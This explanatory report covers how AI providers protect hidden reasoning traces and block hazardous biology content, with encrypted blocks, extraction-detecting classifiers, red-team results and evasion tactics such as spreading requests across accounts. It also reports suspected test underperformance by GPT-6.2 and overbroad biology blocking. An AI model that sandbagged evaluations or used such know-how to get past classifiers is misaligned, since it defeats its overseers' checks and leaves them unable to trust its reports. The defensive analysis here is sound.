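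Before GPT-6.2, OpenAI seems to have restricted encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it. Poixe, a company that resells access to AI models, reported by May 2026 that OpenAI's interface rejected encrypted reasoning from a different organisation. Poixe spreads its customers' requests over many accounts, so conversations often failed on the second turn. It then removed encrypted reasoning from all such requests, and warned that agents might become less consistent and repeat their planning. One reseller's report about an earlier interface is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 works the same way, but if it does, copying the conversation would produce an error, whereas Fable 5.2 continues without one.

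### Partner clouds

The history check also applies to the many customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying it directly from Anthropic. Anthropic counts an Amazon Bedrock account, a Google Cloud project or a Microsoft Foundry project as the customer's account.

Blocks from Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and earlier models can move between Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but blocks from the account-bound models can move only between linked accounts. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation within its own service, AWS or Google Cloud, but does not mention automatic links between the three. A company that moves its work from AWS to Anthropic's own service may therefore lose the reasoning in its open conversations, even though it owns both accounts.

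Whether a model can read another model's reasoning blocks also depends on the platform. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can do so on Anthropic's own service and on the Google-managed version of Google Cloud. It does not extend this to Bedrock, so customers there may lose the reasoning when upgrading to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models have been available through Bedrock since June 2026, and OpenAI warns that supported features differ between AWS regions. Developers who use several clouds need to test each one separately.

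### Private data and old transcripts

A reasoning block can contain private information that its owner cannot see. While comparing invoices, the bookkeeper's assistant might copy a supplier's bank details into its reasoning but leave them out of the answer. If the bookkeeper posts the conversation in a bug report, removing names and account numbers from the readable text would not remove them from the block. Account binding reduces this danger because a stranger who copies the block cannot use it from an unlinked account, but it does not protect against someone who has taken over the bookkeeper's account.

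Deleting the encrypted reasoning blocks before sharing a transcript is safer, and readers lose nothing because they could not read them anyway. The original copy should keep its blocks if the conversation will continue, especially if a tool call's result is still pending.

Transcripts published before the fixes are harder to protect. When Anthropic introduced account binding with Sonnet 5.5, it noted that the change did not affect blocks from earlier models. An old transcript on a public website therefore lacks this protection, even if its owner now uses a newer model. The owner can take the transcript down or delete its blocks, but other people may already have copies. The owner should also replace any password or access key that the assistant handled in that conversation, so that the old one is useless to anyone with a copy.

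## Detecting and refusing requests for the reasoning

Binding a reasoning block keeps strangers from using it, but the model still has access to its own reasoning while it writes an answer, so a user can ask it to copy that reasoning out. Providers therefore train the model to decline such requests. They also run separate checks on the model's input and output.

### Training the model to decline

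OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI trains its models to recognise extraction attempts and refuse to reveal their reasoning, while still explaining whatever a user legitimately asks about. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes the method as adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them.

Unlike a filter, a trained model can give the user part of what they wanted. If someone asks for every thought behind a tax calculation, the model can decline to reproduce its reasoning and explain the calculation instead. It should also handle unusual phrasing better, because it interprets the request in context.

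This safeguard relies on the model under attack to refuse, so a jailbreak that changes the model's judgement defeats it. Jailbreak resistance can also get worse from one version to the next. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The statement covers high-risk requests in general, not reasoning extraction specifically, but it is a good reason to add checks that don't depend on the model's own behaviour.

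### Checking the request

An argument that persuades the model may have no effect on an input classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the input classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 review everything the model reads. Besides the user's latest message, this includes files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected applications.

This breadth lets the classifier catch an instruction hidden in a document that the user never read closely, but it can also cause blocks that puzzle the user. For example, someone who uploads a colleague's prompt template for proofreading might trigger the classifier because the template includes an instruction for a model to write out its reasoning.

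Individual words are a poor guide to what a request is for. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that some of the users OpenAI warned after launching o1 blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. These users were guessing and may have been wrong, but a filter that worked this way would catch many curious people and miss anyone who phrased the request differently.

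A request can also look normal. The Frontier Model Forum describes people who copy a model by asking for its reasoning on hard science problems, or on questions about an image or PDF, and saving it with the question and answer as training data. A student who wants to learn the method might send much the same request. The input classifier runs before the model has written anything, so it cannot check whether the answer contains a helpful explanation or a copy of the trace.

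### Checking the answer

An output classifier can catch leaked reasoning however the request was worded, even if the user never asked for it. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI's output classifiers also check the data a model passes to other tools. An agent might write its reasoning into a file or send it to another program, and a check limited to the chat window would miss either one.

OpenAI appears to have recently extended its classifiers to cover tool data. In September, it said it still needed more checks on tool output, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. By 20 November, OpenAI was listing tool data as covered by its classifiers.

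Reworded reasoning is harder to recognise because it can look like an ordinary worked solution. Examining the request and the answer together helps. Anthropic has published results on this approach for harmful content, but not for reasoning extraction. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier given both the request and the answer more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers, but needed 50% more compute.

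To reduce that cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, which screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier. The first stage can then wrongly flag more requests without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first stage flags 2% of harmless requests and the second clears 95% of those, only 0.1% of harmless requests are blocked, and the second classifier handles about one request in fifty. However, a real attempt is blocked only if both stages flag it, so if each stage catches 99.5% of the attempts it receives, together they catch about 99%. Anthropic's classifier for reasoning extraction also has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

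A refusal can also come too late. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's classifiers have been able to end a stream partway through since the Claude 4 models. Someone collecting reasoning traces would still keep whatever had already arrived.

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI added checks to "detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning". If the provider holds a suspicious passage until a classifier has finished checking it, the requester doesn't receive even the first few lines of a leak, though honest users may notice a pause. Holding every answer until it was complete would be safer but would remove the benefit of streaming, so it makes sense to hold only suspicious-looking passages.

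### Where explanation becomes extraction

Anthropic's classifiers block requests for Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response. Users can still ask Claude to explain its reasoning if they want a new explanation of the answer, written for the reader. The table pairs Anthropic's examples of commonly blocked requests with alternatives it allows for a similar purpose.

| Purpose | Commonly blocked | Allowed |
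|---|---|---|
| Understand an answer | The model's reasoning, verbatim or in full | A short explanation |
| Check a result | A "reasoning" or "trace" field in structured output | The evidence behind the result |
| Follow an agent's work | A running log of its reasoning, or its private notes | A summary of the actions it took |
| See how the model reasoned | A scratchpad section that it fills in before answering | The reasoning summary that Anthropic's interface returns separately |

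The rule allows most conversation. Anthropic says people can still ask Claude questions such as "why did you do that?", and can still ask it to teach them a concept or take them through a code review. Anthropic blocks requests to write the full chain of thought to an external output, because the requester would get the same reasoning wherever it was written.

Some requests fall between these cases and are harder to classify. A developer might use a field called "reasoning" for a one-sentence justification, which reveals no more than a short explanation would. Another might ask for an explanation so detailed that it contains nearly every step of the trace. A classifier has to treat the two differently even though the first looks more like Anthropic's blocked examples. The rule also only partly limits copying, since Javaheri and colleagues found that readily available material can sometimes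 help a copy as much as the full traces.

### Rewriting an old template

Suppose an online shop uses Claude to sort refund requests, with a template written for an older model. The template says: "Think step by step and write all of your thinking in the 'reasoning' field. Then fill in 'decision' with approve, refuse or refer." On a recent Claude model, the template is likely to trigger a block because it asks for the complete reasoning in a fixed output field.

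The developer could replace it with "Fill in 'decision' with approve, refuse or refer. In 'evidence', list the order details and the refund rule that support the decision. In 'explanation', give the reason in one or two sentences." With this version, the developer requests only things that Anthropic allows. Renaming the old field would not solve the problem, because the template would still require all of the model's thinking.

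The shop should lose little from the change, because a reasoning model can work through the case before it fills in any field. Staff who review refused refunds will also find it easier to check an order date and a rule than a page of rough working. If the developer used the old field for debugging, the software can request the reasoning summary and log that instead.

The same instruction may be outside the main template, in a tool description, a system prompt or a skill (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). A tool's input fields can cause the same problem. If the refund assistant has to write its thinking into a field every time it looks up an order, a block could stop it at the first lookup.

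A developer may not notice these blocks at first, because Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Software that checks only for errors will miss it. In the agents that Anthropic hosts for customers, a refusal ends the turn and leaves the session idle, so an overnight job could sit unfinished until someone checks it.

### OpenAI's test with six attacker models

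OpenAI tested its defences with automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Six attacker models tried to recover protected reasoning and adapted their attacks to the system's responses. IT之家 describes the test as black-box, meaning the attackers could not see inside the system. The figures are average success rates pooled across the six attackers.

| Reasoning the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
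|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Earlier reasoning was easier to extract than reasoning from the current request on GPT-6 Astra, but harder on GPT-6.2 Astra. New limits on reusing reasoning blocks probably explain part of this change. OKDIARIO reports that with GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, discards reasoning that follows an edited message and prevents older models from reading it. Those limits do little against attacks on the current request, because the model has only just written the reasoning. The fall from 22.9% to 0.9% for these attacks is therefore probably the better measure of what training and classifiers achieved.

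Even that comparison is complicated because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together. GPT-6.2 Astra might have done better or worse than its predecessor with the old safeguards. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the same attacks on GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards. It is already applying some of the improvements to that model, and the 54.0% figure predates those changes.

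OpenAI also designed and scored the test itself. The press accounts do not report how much of a trace an attacker had to recover to succeed, and a single revealing sentence is far less useful to someone copying the model than a complete solution. They also do not report a false positive rate, which would show how often the same safeguards block honest users. The success rates need to be read alongside such a measure, because a system that refused every request would score 0% on this test and be useless.

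### Anthropic's figures from live traffic

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before, a reduction of 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI measured how often test attacks succeeded, so comparing the two results does not show which company has the better defences.

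Anthropic's figure has the advantage of describing real copiers, who may try methods that no test includes. It also reflects everything Anthropic did to stop them, including account bans and limits on moving reasoning between accounts, so the classifiers are responsible for only part of the result. The figure must also be an estimate, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers switched to a method it does not detect, its count would fall even though they were still taking reasoning.

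A 10- to 100-fold reduction would leave a campaign that once collected a million traces with between 10,000 and 100,000 for the same effort. Even the smaller number is ten times what was used to train s1-32B, though its developers had a much more modest aim than copying a leading commercial model.

Anthropic put the system's false positive rate below 0.1% and called it "roughly as robust" as the one that keeps Claude from helping to build biological weapons. The company is confident enough in this low error rate to charge customers for refusals even when the model has written nothing. It is unclear from the newspaper reports whether the 0.1% is a share of legitimate requests, which is the usual definition, or a share of flags. If it is a share of flags, the system is far more accurate than the usual definition would imply.

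It is also unclear whether flagging an old template counts as a mistake. The refund template does ask for the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who applied the rule literally would call the flag correct, although the shop meant no harm and its customers had to wait. If Anthropic counts such flags as correct, the share of innocent people affected could be well above 0.1%.

### How a low error rate can produce mostly mistaken flags

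The effect of a 0.1% false positive rate depends on how rare real extraction attempts are. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts, and its classifier catches 99% of the attempts but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests.

| | Extraction attempts | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
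| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 |

Of the classifier's 10,989 flags, 990 (about 9%) are correct, so it flags roughly ten legitimate requests for every attempt it catches. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct flags to about 50%. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change that share, because it would add only ten correct flags.

More attempts would also raise the share of flags that are correct. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests were attempts, about 91% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, so attempts may make up much more than one in 10,000 of its requests. Nobody outside the company can work out how many of its flags are mistaken without knowing that proportion.

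A provider can tolerate a low share of correct flags if a flag has mild consequences. The shop's developer, for example, loses some time rewriting a template. Closing an account because of one flag would be much harder to justify, since ten out of every eleven flags in the first example fall on innocent people.

### What repeated attempts change

A low success rate gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If the chance per attempt is 0.9%, the higher of OpenAI's two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of at least one success is about 99%.

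One success is of little use to a company copying a model, though, because it needs traces in bulk. Collecting 1,000 traces would take about 500,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.2%, compared with about 1,900 at 54%. The main benefit of the lower rate is that the company, although it can still get traces, must send so many requests that the campaign becomes expensive and easier to notice.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they probably aren't in practice. An average of 0.2% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that one attack in 500 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who repeats a single randomly chosen attack 500 times has only a 0.2% chance of getting anything, but if the attack works, all 500 attempts succeed. A provider would see long periods without leaks, followed by a large leak that continues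 until the provider fixes the weakness.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances over time. OpenAI's attacker models did this too, so each attack in its test may have consisted of several prompts, and 0.2% may not be the success rate of a single request. The provider can also learn from failed attempts and close the attacker's account. If it does so after the first 20 attempts, the attacker can't make the remaining 480 without another account.

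Organised copiers spread their requests across many accounts. The Tribune reports that over two days in July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests using one extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, an average of about four each at most. A limit of even ten suspicious requests per account would have caught few of these users. OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users only when it searched for the pattern across accounts.

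Classifiers assess each request or exchange separately, so a provider needs another process to connect the attempts and act on all the accounts involved. Counting flags alone would be misleading because false flags on the same account may not be independent. Although the probability of a false flag is one in a thousand, an old template can trigger the classifier every time the software runs, so a busy shop could collect thousands of flags in a day without trying to extract anything. OpenAI therefore combines signals from the requests with signals from the accounts. Thousands of flags from one established shop using one template suggest a developer who needs help, while the same prompt spread across thousands of new accounts is much more likely to be an extraction campaign.

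## Blocking hazardous biological content in answers and reasoning

Before releasing a model, a developer tests how much it could help someone make a biological weapon and chooses safeguards to match that risk. The developer then needs software that can check requests, answers and sometimes the reasoning between them in real time.

### How a provider decides that a model needs safeguards

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. According to the system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model would reach the next level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat without human intervention when connected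 to laboratory equipment.

Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological risk. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for experts whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons. The two companies' scales are similar, although Critical also covers a model that needs no human.

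| Model | Release | Developer's classification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Below CB-2 |

The GPT-5.6 entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 entry comes from OpenAI's safety documentation as thezvi quotes it. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology and is working out four scenarios to guide its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so they share a classification even though Fable has much stricter biology safeguards.

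Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so decisions made before and after that month may not be strictly comparable.

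Models with the same classification can have different safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 classifies that model as CB-1 too. Yet Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 has the broader ones that Anthropic designed for Fable. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to new discoveries, and that Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5. In practice, Anthropic tightens its safeguards as a model approaches CB-2.

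In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks with a browser and other tools, as High without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. It did the same with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that the company did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The post acknowledges that an attacker still needs a laboratory and sensitive materials, but notes that these barriers are not absolute.

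### A laboratory trial with novices

High and CB-1 both rest on the idea that a model can help someone with little training do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

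Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received a protocol or any teaching beyond safety training and four hours on how to use language models. The trial measured how much the models could help without safety classifiers.

Before the trial, the researchers decided to judge it mainly by how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) succeeded.

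This result is weaker evidence against a benefit than it looks, because few people in either group finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with access to models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group's successes came about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one,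 because they chose it afterwards in response to the main comparison's low statistical power.

The models' mistakes seem to have limited the benefit. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with models thought less of their help as the weeks went by.

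### Assessments of stronger models

The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and developers' tests of newer ones give more cause for concern. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

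But the faster work was not necessarily good, and no team in this exercise or earlier ones has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered, and that it overestimated how new its ideas were. These weaknesses are serious in a system that is supposed to replace scarce experts, and they are Anthropic's main evidence that the model remains below CB-2.

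thezvi agrees with that conclusion but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. He also doubts that comparing each model with the last will give warning of a sudden advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, criticised Anthropic's dependence on tests that require a lot of human work, and called for evaluations by third parties.

Outside evaluators have disagreed about OpenAI's latest model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on tasks for the High level and slightly better on tasks for the Critical level. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed on them, deliberately or not. If he is right, the low scores are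 weak evidence of what the model could do for a real attacker.

The trial and the newer assessments cannot be combined directly because they measured different things. Hong and colleagues observed novices doing physical lab work with older models, while Anthropic had graders assess written work that experts produced with a newer one. A model could save an expert two weeks of planning and still be unable to help a novice whose cells keep dying. Models could also have improved enough since 2025 to help that novice a great deal. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would resolve much of this uncertainty.

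For now, the case for strong safeguards rests more on how bad a biological attack could be than on evidence that current models make one likely. According to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report, Anthropic said that older models such as Opus 4 were far below the level needed to help with dangerous research, but that the evidence on current models is no longer clear. The potential severity of an attack is a reasonable basis for precaution, especially given this uncertainty. But the weaker the evidence of danger, the harder it is to justify blocking large areas of legitimate biology, so it matters how precisely a provider can block hazardous content.

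### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic builds its biology classifiers from a written set of rules, called a constitution, that defines which categories of content to block and which to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes using the constitution to generate many synthetic training examples. For instance, a rule might allow explanations of how vaccines work and forbid practical help with making a pathogen more dangerous. A language model can then write thousands of allowed and forbidden requests and answers based on that rule.

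The researchers also varied the examples so the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. They added large pools of harmless requests and answers to keep it from blocking too much. They trained two classifiers this way, one to check the user's input and the other to check the model's output as it streamed.

This method lets a provider change the rules, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful content. In testing, the classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to another model. Anthropic recorded a further drop of about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, according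 to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Such large reductions suggest that the original rules were much too broad for ordinary users. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but it has a commercial interest in that claim. Outsiders would need to test both versions to confirm it.

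The rules have also become much broader. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers for a narrow category, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not intend them to block general scientific discussion, though harmless text that looked like a code or cipher could trigger them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the Fable classifiers catch "a large fraction" of dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design, and advises professional biologists to use something else for now.

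This difference in scope makes accuracy claims harder to interpret. Anthropic lists biology among the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but under broad rules, blocking a harmless virology question may count as correct.

### The 2025 classifiers and their successor

Anthropic reported that the 2025 classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic, both of which were problems for a commercial service. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both figures and make the system harder to defeat.

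The researchers' testers found that harmful material could get past the 2025 design when each classifier saw only one side of a conversation. The researchers addressed this with an "exchange classifier," which checks the request and the answer together, and later added the first stage, which uses less compute.

Anthropic tested each version by offering rewards to people who could defeat it. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field, and tried them on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it produced answers detailed enough to score at least half of what a model without safeguards would score on the same marking scheme.

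| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | About two thirds |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | Less than one fifth |

Compute use is given relative to the exchange classifier's. The improvement in robustness is encouraging but rests on small numbers. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could be partly luck. The two-stage system's result is stronger evidence of improvement, because testers found five vulnerabilities when the 2025 rate would have produced about eleven.

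The saving in computing is much clearer, although the two stages were not the main reason for it. An updated version of the more powerful classifier alone cut the system's computing to a third, and the first stage and other changes account for the rest of the saving. The first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second, but it still used about 77% of the computing because it had to process all the traffic.

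To reduce that cost, Cunningham and colleagues added linear probes. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write next. A probe reuses these numbers, so it needs almost no computing of its own. At each token t, it takes the activations aₜ and calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training data have only one label for each exchange, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. A dangerous answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those would also flag many safe answers.

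To address this, the researchers focused training on the tokens that best reveal harmful content and averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens. In a window of ten tokens, one score of 8 and nine zeros average 0.8, so one odd word is unlikely to cause an entire answer to be flagged.

In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. This uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The system may still be vulnerable, since experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

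In a trial on live traffic, Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 per million, compared with 3,800 refusals per million under the 2025 system. The 500 include any real attempts to obtain hazardous content, so the number of mistaken flags is at most about 500 per million.

However, the 0.05% figure is an average across all traffic, and the rate among biologists could be much higher. If one exchange in a hundred concerned biology and all the flags fell on those exchanges, the classifier would flag 5% of them. The figure also comes from rules about weapons, so it cannot be applied to the much broader classifiers on Fable.

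### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also screens for hazardous biological content in two stages but divides the work differently. According to its GPT-5 system card, a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model classifies the answer under OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats, and that category determines whether the user can see the answer.

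Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, so it would probably clear the student's question about yearly influenza vaccines immediately. OpenAI's first stage checks whether the topic is biology, so it would pass the question to the reasoning model, which should then recognise it as harmless. OpenAI's approach makes the first decision easier, since biology is easier to recognise than danger, but every ordinary biology question then needs the second check, which takes more compute.

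A reasoning model can also use more context than a small classifier, which should help with requests where a few details separate research from weapons work. But it is slower, and it can misjudge requests, as any language model can. The designs alone don't show which company's system blocks more dangerous content or fewer legitimate questions. OpenAI may also have changed its monitors since GPT-5. It says only that it adapted the GPT-5.6 safeguards to the capabilities of each of the three models.

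OpenAI's 2025 post lists other safeguards besides the monitors, including training models to handle dual-use requests safely, enforcement against misuse, testing by outside experts and security controls. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a form of training called safe completions, which focuses on keeping forbidden content out of the answer. In biology, a model trained this way might explain the general principle behind a technique but leave out the practical details.

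### Hazardous content in the reasoning

A safe answer can follow an unsafe trace, as in the poisoning example from Li and colleagues. Some mention of the danger in the trace is unavoidable, because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. A trace that only identifies a request as weapons-related gives a reader nothing useful, but if the model works out a method before refusing, the trace contains the information the refusal was meant to withhold.

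The risk from hazardous content in a reasoning trace depends on who can read the trace. Users of an open model such as DeepSeek's R1 can read all of it, so a refusal in the final answer provides little protection. When a provider withholds the trace, hazardous content can still reach the user if someone extracts the trace, if a summary repeats the content or if an agent acts on it.

Providers can reduce these risks through redaction, which hides the dangerous part of a trace and leaves the rest readable. Redaction was most useful when Claude 3.7 Sonnet still showed users its full reasoning, because Anthropic could encrypt only the part that its safety systems had flagged. Withholding the whole trace also reduces these risks.

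Neither method removes the content from the conversation. When the customer's software returns the encrypted reasoning, the model can read it again and may use it in its next answer. A user who received a refusal could then ask an innocent-looking follow-up question and get an answer that depends on the hidden material, so the provider has to check each new answer, even after a refusal.

A provider should pass summaries of a model's reasoning through the same classifier as its answers. The model that writes the summary can leave out dangerous details, but it is meant to describe the reasoning accurately, and an accurate description of a hazardous method may also be hazardous.

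Screening the trace directly is harder. Wu and colleagues found that most of the classifiers they tested did worst on traces, which tend to be long and contain many ideas that the model later rejects. Linear probes might help because they read the model's activations, which it produces while reasoning as well as answering. But Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on exchanges between users and models, so it is unclear whether the probes work as well on hidden reasoning.

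Even with an accurate classifier, the provider must decide how to respond to a flagged trace. Stopping the model as soon as a trace mentions a hazard would interrupt many traces that were heading for a refusal or a safe explanation. It seems better to examine the answer more closely after a flag, and to stop the model only when the trace contains detailed practical help. Another option is to train the model to keep such content out of its reasoning, but OpenAI has objected that this kind of pressure could teach the model to conceal its thinking.

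Checking the data an agent passes to its tools also matters for biology, because an agent that has worked out something dangerous might send it to a design program and then report only that it has finished.

Hazardous material can also enter a conversation through files, memory and search results, which Anthropic's classifiers check along with the user's message. If they checked only the message, someone could put a dangerous question in a document and ask the model to answer it. The drawback is that a student who wants help with the grammar in a folder of lecture notes may trigger the biology classifier if the folder contains a virology paper.

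## Keeping legitimate biology work possible

A vaccine researcher might ask which changes to influenza's surface proteins would let the virus escape existing antibodies, because a good vaccine has to anticipate them. Someone who wants to defeat existing vaccines could ask the same question in the same words. A classifier given only the text scores both requests the same, so no threshold can separate them. If 1,000 researchers and one attacker ask it, the provider has to answer or refuse them all.

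A more accurate classifier would help with harmless questions that only look dangerous, but this question is dual-use. To treat the two people differently, the provider has to know something about them that isn't in the request. If it doesn't, it can look for a response between a full answer and a refusal.

### After a biology flag

The simplest response is to block the request. This denies help to an attacker but also to a legitimate researcher, who will probably have more questions of the same kind.

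Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for a 2025 model, suggests that users whose messages were wrongly blocked rephrase them or explain their legitimate purpose. It also suggests avoiding biology if the application doesn't need it. This advice is useful for a programmer whose encoded data triggered the filter by mistake, but a virologist can't avoid biology. The provider also can't give much weight to a stated purpose, because an attacker can easily invent one.

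Users can still ask Claude Opus 5.5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. When its classifiers flag a dual-use request in virology, toxicology or molecular design, the main response is to rerun the request on a fallback model, Opus 5, which has narrower biology safeguards. This first check therefore determines which model answers, and a request for help with a weapon should still fail on Opus 5.

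Flagged requests go to a weaker model because its answers should be less dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for these requests. Users should get better answers, but the arrangement is safe only if Opus 5 is also too weak to give an attacker serious help. Anthropic has to reassess this each time it upgrades the fallback model.

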